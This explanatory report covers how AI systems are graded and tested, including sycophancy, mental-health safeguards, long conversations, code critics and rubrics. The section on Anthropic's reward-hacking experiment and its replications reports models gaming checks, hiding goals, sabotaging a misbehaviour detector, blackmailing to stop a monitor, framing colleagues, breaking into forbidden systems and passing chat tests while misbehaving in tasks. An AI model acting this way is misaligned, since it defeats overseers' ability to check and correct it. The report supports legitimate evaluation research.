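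OpenAI made two further changes in the autumn. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new evaluations for its October model, including one for emotional reliance. The company also let users choose among several personalities, an option it had proposed in its first account of the April failure.

The remaining promises are harder for outsiders to verify. OpenAI promised the alpha phase only "in some cases", so a launch without one doesn't break the promise. Unless OpenAI holds a model back because of testers' doubts and says so, the public can't confirm that such doubts can block a launch.

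The commercial pressure to please users remains. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

### Sycophancy measurements in 2026

Newer models are not always less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares three generations of Google's Gemini models using several thousand scored responses, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy. The average score was 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. The rise from 2.0 to 2.5 was statistically significant but had a small effect size, and it came mainly from particular models and kinds of prompt. Gemini 2.0 and 3.0 did not differ significantly.

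Other tests examine whether a model holds its position when a user keeps arguing. *SPINE* (2026), for instance, measures sycophancy under pressure over several turns, which a test of single responses can't do.

The Gemini results also show that a model's apparent improvement depends on the baseline. Gemini 3.0 was clearly better than Gemini 2.5, but it had only returned to about the level of Gemini 2.0. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 similarly measure progress from GPT-4o, a model already known for sycophancy.

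## ChatGPT and users in distress: harms that no single response shows

GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 was obvious from single responses, and users complained almost immediately. Other harms build up over many messages, so a tester who grades one response at a time may never see them.

OpenAI acknowledged this risk in a statement of 26 August 2025, *Helping people when they need it most*. The company wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates the safeguards.

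OpenAI also described a user who hasn't slept for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might think the user is playing and reinforce the belief by asking curious questions about it. A tester would reject the late answer in the conversation about suicide, but might find no response in the conversation about driving that looks so plainly wrong.

The statement followed what OpenAI called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. A California couple, Maria and Matt Raine, allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. In 2026 OpenAI reported that a court had coordinated multiple mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. Coordinating the cases doesn't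 decide whether their allegations are true.

### The clinicians and their grades

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They belonged to a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal responses to difficult prompts, some graded responses from different models, and some gave general advice.

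Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 responses. The table shows the results beside OpenAI's own measurements.

| | Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses graded by clinicians | 677 | 630 | 507 |
| Fall in undesired responses since GPT-4o, by clinicians' grades | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Fall in undesired responses in real use since the August GPT-5, by OpenAI's estimate | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
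| Desired behaviour in automated tests, August and October GPT-5 | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

The improvement of 65 to 80 per cent that opens OpenAI's report is the company's own estimate. The clinicians made a different comparison, between the new model and GPT-4o, so their figures can't confirm it. All these reductions are relative, so a 39 per cent reduction could take undesired responses from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent, or from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent.

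The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built the new ones, for mental health and emotional reliance, around cases that its existing models handled badly. If two models are equally good but fail on different prompts, and a developer tests both on the prompts that one of them fails, the other will look much better. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use. The same update slightly raised the model's hallucination rate on SimpleQA, from 49 to 52 per cent.

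The clinicians' grades have a different limitation, because members of the same network had helped describe what a good response looks like. Grades from a second group that had no part in that work, like the one that judged InstructGPT, would be a stronger check.

### Counting rare conversations

OpenAI's estimates imply that about 700 of every million people who use ChatGPT in a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 1,500 have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 1,500 show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups can overlap. The estimates describe signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and OpenAI says they may change significantly as its methods improve.

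Small detection errors can greatly change such counts because the conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01 per cent of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector finds 90 of those 100 but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other messages. It will flag about 1,090 messages, of which about 8 per cent are real cases. Halving the rate of wrong flags would reduce the total to about 590 without any change in the users.

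Testers who read a random sample would see almost none of these conversations, so OpenAI also tests its models on hard cases chosen in advance.

### What clinicians disagree about

Clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI doesn't say which responses divided them, but other work suggests some likely disagreements.

Clinicians may disagree about whether a chatbot should encourage a person in crisis to keep talking to it. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* notes that many see such encouragement as central to crisis intervention, but calls the safest course for an AI system an open question. A similar disagreement could arise over one of OpenAI's examples of a good response, in which a user tells ChatGPT that they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT replies that the user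 deserves connection with others too, then asks what makes its conversations feel easier. One clinician might approve of the question because it helps the user reflect, while another might object that it prolongs the conversation the user relies on.

Clinicians may also weigh the parts of a response differently. Sentio's study of six AI systems found that none met all five of its safety criteria. The systems gave specific resources, such as a hotline number, much less often than they encouraged people to seek help. If a response is warm and urges the user to find help but gives no number, a clinician who can give only a single label has to decide whether the omission outweighs the rest. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers seeking grants, recommends separate pass-or-fail grades for separate qualities. Separate grades would at least show which quality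 the clinicians disagreed about.

### What 71 to 77 per cent agreement implies

By the same calculation as for InstructGPT's testers, this rate of agreement could mean that 82 to 87 per cent of clinicians favoured the more common verdict on each response. The majority of a panel of three would then reach that verdict 92 to 95 per cent of the time, so a developer could get fairly dependable labels by paying for two more grades per response.

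The same rate could also result from much deeper disagreement. Suppose all clinicians agree on 48 per cent of responses and divide evenly on the other 52 per cent. Any two would still agree 74 per cent of the time. But on more than half the responses, the label "correct" or "incorrect" would depend on who graded it, and extra graders would only confirm the split. To tell these situations apart, a developer needs to know the spread of verdicts on each response.

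Some agreement also occurs by chance. Two clinicians who each passed 80 per cent of responses at random would agree 68 per cent of the time, so an agreement rate of 71 per cent would be little better than chance. If each passed only half, they would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, and 71 per cent would be well above that.

Disagreement among clinicians is less of a problem when comparing models. Suppose the true rate of undesired responses fell from 40 to 20 per cent, and clinicians mislabelled 15 per cent of good and bad responses alike. They would record a fall from 43 to 29 per cent, which is about a third instead of a half. Such random mistakes make an improvement look smaller, but a shared preference for the new model's style could make it look larger, particularly if the clinicians knew which model had written each response.

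### Four acceptable replies

Even perfect agreement on how to grade single responses would leave some harms undetected. In an invented conversation, a man tells a chatbot that two colleagues stopped talking when he walked into the office kitchen. The chatbot replies that this sounds uncomfortable and asks whether it has happened before. He writes that it happened last week too, and that nobody asked him to lunch. The chatbot sympathises and suggests that he write down such incidents to see whether there is a pattern.

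The next day he lists three more incidents and concludes that his colleagues must be talking about him. The chatbot replies that he may be right, though there could be other explanations, and that his notes will help him judge. He then says that he will eat at his desk from now on and talk to the chatbot instead. The chatbot answers that taking some space is reasonable and that he can come back whenever he likes.

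A tester shown only one of these replies and the message before it would probably approve the reply. The replies are kind, and one mentions other explanations. Over four turns, though, the man has come to see an awkward silence as proof of a conspiracy and has withdrawn from the people who might have shown him he was wrong.

A tester who read the whole conversation might notice the drift, but couldn't learn from it whether the user was still eating alone a month later or whether his colleagues really were shunning him. If they were, keeping notes and taking some space might have been good advice.

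Training on grades for separate replies can make such sequences much more common. Suppose a model endorses the user's interpretation 60 per cent of the time, independently at each turn. In a conversation with four replies, it will endorse the interpretation every time in 13 per cent of cases. If training raises the rate per reply to 80 per cent because graders like each endorsement, this will happen in 41 per cent of cases. An increase of a third in the rate for single replies therefore more than triples the rate of unbroken endorsement.

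### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft had run into problems with long conversations in February 2023, when it opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. The company's post about the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, reported that Bing could become repetitive in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that users could provoke it into responses that did not match its "designed tone". Microsoft suggested that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

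Microsoft reported that 71 per cent of users gave Bing's AI-powered answers a thumbs-up, but those ratings of individual answers did not show what happened in a two-hour session.

Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?* recounts that at the launch, Sarah Bird, a leader of Microsoft's responsible AI work, described a new way of using generative tools to identify risks. Microsoft's post doesn't describe the tests, so it doesn't show whether they included long sessions. But the company admitted that it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for social entertainment, and wrote that such a product "can't be done solely in the lab".

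Microsoft then limited each session to five questions. This prevented long conversations but didn't improve the model's behavior in them. The same limit would be hard to apply to a chatbot that people turn to in distress, because it might cut somebody off in the middle of a crisis.

### Testing conversations instead of prompts

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) argues against relying on single prompts and refusal rates. Its recommendations come from the company's experience, not from an experiment. Anthropic wants a safety evaluation to measure whether a response makes harm more or less likely, including harm the user doesn't intend, as when somebody asks about a drug dose.

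A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, but it would give no support to a person in danger. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic regards declining to engage with a user in crisis as a failure in itself. The company therefore recommends measuring both harmful compliance and needless refusal.

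Single-prompt tests also miss gradual changes of purpose. Business Standard describes an example in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but together they can reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. In Anthropic's tests, one AI model plays the user and adapts to the tested model's replies. The tested model fails the conversation if any of its replies is inappropriate.

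Earlier results from Anthropic suggest that tests of single requests can miss large differences in how safely models respond over a conversation. In a post about protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2 per cent of single requests involving clear risk, and the newer Claude Opus 4.5 to 98.6 per cent. In tests with several turns, Opus 4.1 scored 56 per cent and Opus 4.5 scored 86 per cent. The longer tests also covered more, such as whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing, so length alone may not explain the lower scores.

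A model can score lower on long conversations without getting worse as they go on, because each reply is another chance to fail. If each reply has a 99 per cent chance of being appropriate, only 82 per cent of conversations with 20 replies will contain no failure. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by measuring the share of safe responses at each turn, including turns after the first unsafe response. It found that safety declined over long conversations, and its results suggest that increasingly dangerous prompts were not the cause. This supports OpenAI's statement that length itself can weaken safeguards.

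Failing a conversation for one bad reply can also miss harm. No reply to the man in the office kitchen was bad by itself, so his conversation would pass unless the grader judged each reply in light of everything before it. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) looks for nine harmful behaviours, including validating harmful beliefs and displacing human connection, and seven protective ones. Its researchers caution that a conversation with no harmful behaviour may still lack adequate crisis support.

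OpenAI also tested long conversations for its October 2025 update, and estimated that its latest models remained over 95 per cent reliable in them. The comparison it published covered users asking for self-harm instructions, where a single bad reply is enough to show the failure. A high score on that test is weak evidence of whether a model gradually reinforces a user's beliefs.

OpenAI has since worked on risks that become clear only over time. In 2026 it described safety summaries, a feature it uses in situations involving self-harm or harm to others. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. This result is reassuring about side effects, but it also means that ordinary preference grades would have given OpenAI no reason to add the feature. *How we measure alignment*, written after the release of documents on GPT-6.2, still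 lists longer interactions among the areas where OpenAI is expanding its tests.

### Simulated users and real ones

An obvious objection to these tests is that a language model playing a distressed person isn't distressed. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the simulated user writes a short plan before each message to steer the conversation towards the next move in the researchers' scenario. It keeps its messages brief, reveals things gradually and varies its typing. Five of the project's own experts rated how realistic its behaviour was from 1 to 10, without knowing which model was replying. They could judge whether the messages looked human, but not whether the model's replies would have calmed or upset a real person.

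The choice of simulated user also determines what a test measures. *CompanionSafe* (2026) covers 1,300 scenarios at each of four lengths, from one turn to seven, and instructs its simulated users to target a particular weakness. This can show how a companion chatbot responds under pressure, but not how often ordinary users encounter a failure. The researchers who assessed companion chatbots for vulnerable users chose 20-turn conversations because most of their trial conversations had converged by about turn 15. Real conversations may not converge in this way, and a person can return to the same worry for months.

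Developers still have good reasons to use simulations. They can't ethically expose people in crisis to an untested model to see whether it harms them, and a simulation lets them test many models on the same scenario and repeat the test after each change. In its guidance for grant applicants, Anthropic calls simulated users "useful but imperfect" and asks researchers to check them against real use where possible. Developers can also have a new model continue real past conversations, as OpenAI later did for GPT-5.4, but the new reply can't change what the person went on to do.

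To find out whether a model's replies helped or harmed people, researchers would have to follow consenting users for weeks and compare those who had used different versions. The study would have to be very large because crises are rare. By OpenAI's estimate, a random sample would need about 1.4 million weekly users to include 1,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

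## Anthropic's coding experiment: good behaviour in chat, bad behaviour in tasks

Developers now sell models both for chat and as agents, which write and run code or handle a user's email. A model that gets good grades for its chat replies may still behave badly as an agent. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model that learned to cheat at programming tasks and then misbehaved in many other ways. When they tried to correct it with RLHF, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in programming work.

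Anthropic released the study on 21 November 2025. According to CyberScoop, 21 people worked on it, including some from Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

### How the model learned to cheat

The researchers began with a pretrained model, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant, and gave it information about ways to cheat. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a replication from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes two versions of this step. The researchers either trained the model on invented articles and papers about cheating or put hints in its instructions.

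Anthropic then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks it had used in its real training, with rewards based on automatic checks. The model learned to make the checks report success without solving the problem. This is reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model went on to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to share its developer's aims. When one user asked about its goals, the model reasoned privately that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers, then replied that it wanted to help people. When the researchers asked for help with code for the safety study itself, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. Nobody had trained or instructed the model to deceive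 anyone.

Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced it with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, on 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect. General misbehaviour rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

One explanation is that the model already associates cheating with bad character. Golechha and colleagues suggest that it generalises from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model".

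### Why chat grades did not correct the agent

MacDiarmid and colleagues used chat-like prompts for their RLHF. This might correct the model's behaviour only in chat, because the exponential formula given earlier for InstructGPT applies to each prompt separately and doesn't determine how the model responds to prompts for which nobody graded responses. Two models that reply identically in chat get identical grades, even if one sabotages code and the other doesn't.

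Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misbehaves on 30 per cent of chat prompts and 30 per cent of agent tasks. Testers grade only chat, giving good replies 1 and bad ones 0. With an optimisation pressure (β) of 4, misbehaviour in chat falls to 0.8 per cent. If none of the improvement carries over to agent tasks, misbehaviour there stays at 30 per cent. A developer whose final test is 95 per cent chat would measure an overall misbehaviour rate of about 2 per cent.

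Improvements sometimes carry over to other settings, as some of InstructGPT's did from English to French. But the model in Anthropic's experiment had already earned rewards for cheating in code, and the chat grades didn't penalise that cheating. The model could do well in both kinds of training by behaving differently in each setting.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, measured how much a model's behaviour can depend on the setting. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to imitate a mixture of ordinary helpful chat and code with undisclosed security flaws, then asked the models general questions, such as how to make money quickly. Even when flawed code made up 90 per cent of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1 per cent. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the models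 to format their answers as Python code, the rates rose to 25.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 43.3 per cent for GPT-4.1.

Only the format had changed, so the models had not lost the tendency to misbehave. Models trained first on the flawed code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good chat could also pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code. These models learned by imitation, so the experiment isn't a direct test of RLHF, but it does show that a model can pass tests in chat and seriously misbehave elsewhere.

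### Closing loopholes, widening the training, permitting the cheating

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported success with three remedies, the most direct of which was to prevent the cheating. Jose and Stastny also trained models on a version of their tasks without the loopholes, and these models misbehaved less than the ones that had learned to cheat. But a developer has to find the loopholes first, and The Decoder notes that blocking every one is technically difficult.

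A developer can also use a wider range of prompts in safety training. In the invented example, grading agent tasks as well as chat would reduce misbehaviour in both. The 10,000 examples in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment suggest that more chat data is a poor substitute. Even with a wider range of prompts, the developer may overlook some settings in which the model will work.

One remedy, called inoculation prompting, changes how the training prompt describes cheating without trying to stop it. In one prompt, Jose and Stastny told the model that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learns to cheat, but it is following its instructions when it does so. If the prompt forbids cheating and the model earns a reward by cheating anyway, training also rewards disobedience. In Anthropic's experiment, strict warnings against cheating produced far more misbehaviour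 than prompts that encouraged it. Anthropic uses the technique in training Claude, as a backstop for loopholes it has missed.

Jose and Stastny call inoculation prompting the most reliable of Anthropic's remedies, and it also worked in their own experiment. Models that cheated with permission scored about the same for misbehaviour as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues had less success when they tried six wordings on one small model. The highest rates of misbehaviour on two of their tests came from models trained with inoculation prompts.

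Inoculation prompting may also hide misbehaviour instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained this way looked well behaved on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even when the two had opposite meanings. The effect was weaker but still present when the models learned from their own responses or from examples that included reasoning. Anthropic's reinforcement learning probably has both features, so these results may overstate the problem for Claude.

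Jose and Stastny tried to give the permission in advance. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when the researchers argued with it. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents. On a combined measure of misbehaviour, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A tester who had questioned the model about its views would have expected it to misbehave less than the others.

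### Replications with open models

Golechha and colleagues repeated Anthropic's experiment with four open models because outsiders can't inspect Claude or the tasks used to train it. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The table shows the four runs in which models learned to cheat after training on documents alone. In the agent tasks, a model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, or falsely accuse a colleague of breaking a rule to gain influence.

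| Model and run | General questions | Questions about alignment | Stopping a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

A developer who relied on the two sets of questions would have missed most of this misbehaviour. The models had received only brief instruction training, so chat grades can't explain the gap between chat and tasks. Some of the gap may reflect how tempting each scenario was. The larger model misbehaved significantly more than a version trained without the loopholes. The increase was less certain for the smaller model, because its version trained without loopholes had also become slightly worse.

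OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B did not learn to cheat from the documents alone. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with hints in the prompt, both models learned to cheat, but GPT-OSS-120B then scored significantly lower for misbehaviour than before. The researchers suggest that their results may have been weaker because their models were too small, did not associate cheating with wrongdoing as strongly as Claude does, or memorised a few tricks without learning a general habit of cheating. They had also rewritten the original scoring, which sometimes counted confused or philosophical answers from open models as misaligned.

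### How realistic the experiment was

Anthropic's researchers gave the model information about cheating and selected tasks on which cheating was possible, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces a model that behaves well in chat but badly in tasks.

The documents may have contributed to the misbehaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that the documents alone did not increase it. But in the British replication, two of the four models misbehaved significantly more after training on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny saw a similar rise on one of their tests, although their documents praised cheating. Learning to cheat then increased misbehaviour much further.

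Golechha and colleagues still consider the set-up plausible, because real training data could easily include documents about reward hacking and may already do so.

Two of the original researchers, Monte MacDiarmid and Evan Hubinger, made a stronger case with Qi, Wright and colleagues in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). The team trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew to be hackable. They consider this a plausible proxy for a real training run at a company that had made little effort to prevent cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key, although its instructions put those systems off limits. The model never did this before the training. The researchers tentatively suggest that reward hacking contributed to the real break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

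The new model's misbehaviour depended on whether there was an evident way to earn a high score, and it appeared aligned when a test had no obvious grader or misbehaving wouldn't have raised the score. Qi and colleagues also found no sign of the research sabotage that MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported. The two experiments therefore support different accounts of what cheating teaches. The earlier model seemed to acquire a generally bad character, while the new one seemed to pursue high scores by almost any means, but either could pass a friendly conversation with a tester.

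Released models may have a milder version of the problem. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often behave worse in practice than Anthropic's published safety reports suggest. This is one user's impression, not a measurement.

### Reading a report and checking an action

Grading agent tasks helps only if testers can see what the agent did. Anthropic's model could have described its weak detection tool in an acceptable message, and a tester would have had to read or run the code to find the fault.

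*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) studied a simpler case, in which a user tells a model how to carry out a job. In all ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to open 50 files individually, then used a shortcut that processed them together. The final summary might look the same either way, but the software running the model records each action in a log, which shows the difference.

Shin asked ten non-expert volunteers to read the text of 29 pairs of sessions and decide whether the model had complied fully, partly or only in words. One volunteer had information about the model's actions, so Shin excluded that person from the main result. The model had complied in 15 cases, and the majority vote of the other nine volunteers identified none of them. Agreement among the nine was κ = 0.130, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Including the tenth volunteer reduced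 it to 0.074. Scoring from the logs was at least 95 per cent accurate.

Random guessing could also produce the score of zero out of 15. If nine people chose among three labels at random, at least five would choose "complied" only about 14 per cent of the time, so they would miss all 15 compliant sessions about one time in ten. Shin defends the sample size by counting 261 observations, but these are nine people's judgements of the same 29 pairs, so they aren't independent. Shin acknowledges that experts might do better. The models were also old by the time the study appeared.

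Shin also offers a proof that nobody can reliably detect such lapses from text. The proof shows that readers can't recover information that a text doesn't contain, but a report may still contain clues. Six language models that judged the same sessions were right 40 to 53 per cent of the time on average, somewhat better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Shin calls these results preliminary.

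The models' behaviour is better evidence that the difference between text and action matters. Across six models, compliance was 97 per cent when the user asked for a written reason for each decision, which a reader can see in the response. It was 4 per cent when the user asked the model to hide personal details before analysing a file, and 0 per cent when the user asked it to open files individually. Shin attributes the gap to training that rewards only the text of a response, but did not compare models trained with and without such rewards. The availability of a shortcut also mattered, since removing it raised compliance with the instruction to open files individually from 0 to 75 per cent.

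## CriticGPT and its successors: helping or replacing the human grader

Even testers who can see everything a model did may lack the time or knowledge to judge it. A developer can give them a second language model that looks for errors, or replace them with a model or program that does the grading. Either way, people still have to decide what counts as an error and check whether the model or program finds it.

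### Planting bugs to train a critic

OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, reads a question and an answer and writes comments on the answer's faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was trained with RLHF to review code. A tester who can't find a bug also can't tell whether a critique has found it, so the researchers had testers insert bugs into the code themselves.

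A tester added a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked for bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The same tester then ranked their own description alongside three critiques written by models. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily see which critiques mentioned it. The remaining steps were the same as InstructGPT's.

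When the researchers used only code without planted bugs, testers agreed less often about which critique was better, and the resulting critics did much worse in automated tests.

One task asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's location began with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a folder called /safedir2. CriticGPT spotted this security flaw but also exaggerated minor issues elsewhere in the code.

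### What the critic caught and what it invented

McAleese and colleagues compared critiques written by people, models, and people working with CriticGPT. The human reviewers came from the pool that graded ChatGPT's responses and had a median of five years' Python programming experience. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. Those working with CriticGPT started from its comments, and often deleted some but less often added their own.

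Other testers then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives the results for natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself and an earlier tester had caught.

| Comparison | How often testers preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT or a person alone | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT or a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT | 62.7% |

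Testers preferred the models' critiques of planted bugs to people's more than 80 per cent of the time, and the models caught many more of the bugs. The researchers thought the main reason was that people wrote shorter reviews, and the next was that they didn't know some Python libraries well enough.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the work, states the second result more strongly, claiming that people with help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". That figure is how often a second tester preferred the assisted critique, not the share of bugs found, and 50 per cent would mean no difference.

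The preferences also don't show that a person with CriticGPT did better than CriticGPT alone, but adding the person did reduce false alarms. CriticGPT reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. The teams fell in between and were about as thorough as CriticGPT.

Longer critiques tend to identify more real bugs, but also more bugs that don't exist. The researchers built a search that generated 28 candidate critiques and chose between them using the reward model's score plus a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, and so more of both kinds of bug report. They did not know which balance would give the best training data, because testing each setting would have required a separate round of data collection and training.

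CriticGPT also found faults in responses that testers had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem in such a response, a tester who read its critique agreed 24 per cent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the grade. A second tester who graded "flawless" responses without a critique gave a similarly low grade only 6 per cent of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24 per cent covers only responses that CriticGPT had criticised. If it criticised half of the "flawless" responses, testers would have agreed on a serious problem in 12 per cent of them all. Some testers may also have believed a false criticism.

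In a separate experiment, critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help testers judge solutions to difficult contest problems. The testers had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, and could not run either. The critic had one attempt at finding the flaw, on problems that ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve correctly.

McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training a model on the assisted grades made it write better code. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better code, but warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own.

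### From critic to code reviewer

In June 2024 OpenAI wrote that it was starting to build models like CriticGPT into its grading for RLHF. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that OpenAI uses to review its engineers' code. Trębacz, who had also worked on CriticGPT, and her colleagues judged that CriticGPT had been built for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical use. The new reviewer can search a whole project and run its code. In their tests, these abilities helped a model catch more critical faults with fewer false alarms than when it was given only the changed lines.

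The team wants the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit is positive:

chance of being right × cost saved − cost of checking − chance of being wrong × cost of a false alarm

As an invented example, suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10. If catching the bug would save an hour, the comment is worth making when it is more than 21 per cent likely to be right. If catching it would save only 6 minutes, the comment must be more than 94 per cent likely to be right. A reviewer that ignored this difference would give engineers so many minor complaints that they would stop reading its comments.

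During training, Trębacz and colleagues reverse these priorities. They accept more false alarms from automatic checks on a model's responses, because no engineer has to read them and a missed bug could be rewarded many times. These checks can also use information about the task that a reviewer of real code would lack. The researchers therefore build the training checks separately from the reviewer of real code. They warn that a model trained too hard to pass an over-sensitive check may start writing overcautious code.

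### Grading by written principles

CriticGPT helped testers, but Anthropic had already replaced some of them. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wrote a short list of principles for judging whether a response is harmful, then trained a model in two stages. In the first stage, the model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, used one of the principles to criticise each answer, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers.

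In the second stage, the model wrote pairs of responses. An AI grader read each pair together with a principle and chose the response that fitted it better. These choices trained a reward model, and reinforcement learning followed as usual. Human testers still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

Much of what testers had decided individually now depended on how the principles were worded. Suppose a user asks for help reading their partner's private messages. One response flatly refuses, and another declines but offers to talk about the user's suspicions. A principle that favours the less harmful response gives the grader little reason to choose between them. If the principle also favours responses that aren't evasive, the grader should choose the second. A badly worded principle can affect every comparison that uses it, not just those graded by one careless tester.

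The AI grader also has to interpret the principle, and its interpretation comes from its own training. An outsider who reads the list therefore can't know exactly what the grader will reward.

### Grading by experts' criteria

A rubric gives an AI grader more specific instructions. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 doctors wrote criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion applies to one conversation and carries positive or negative points, and an AI grader marks the responses.

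In an invented example, a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a fever. The rubric gives 10 points for telling them to get medical help immediately and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and deducts 8 for suggesting aspirin. A response that urges them to get help but also suggests aspirin earns 2 points out of 15, or 13 per cent. The AI grader only has to check whether the response suggests aspirin, because the rubric already accounts for the danger to babies.

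Most of the medical judgement is now in the criteria and their points. If no doctor had thought to penalise aspirin, the same response would have scored 67 per cent. But with separate criteria, it is possible to find out why a response scored badly, and doctors can correct one criterion without grading everything again.

### Grading by a test or a known answer

For mathematics and programming, developers often use verifiable rewards, which don't require a language model to grade answers. People still choose the problems, write the answer keys and tests, and decide which differences between an answer and the key matter.

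That last decision is harder than it sounds. One question in the audit described in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), and the key had (√6/18)P. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second. But the benchmark's program compared how the expressions were written and gave the model no credit.

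The table breaks down the audit's 152 cases from public sources by question set, and adds HLE-Physics, a harder set that experts wrote.

| Question set | Faulty question or key | Correct answer marked wrong | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
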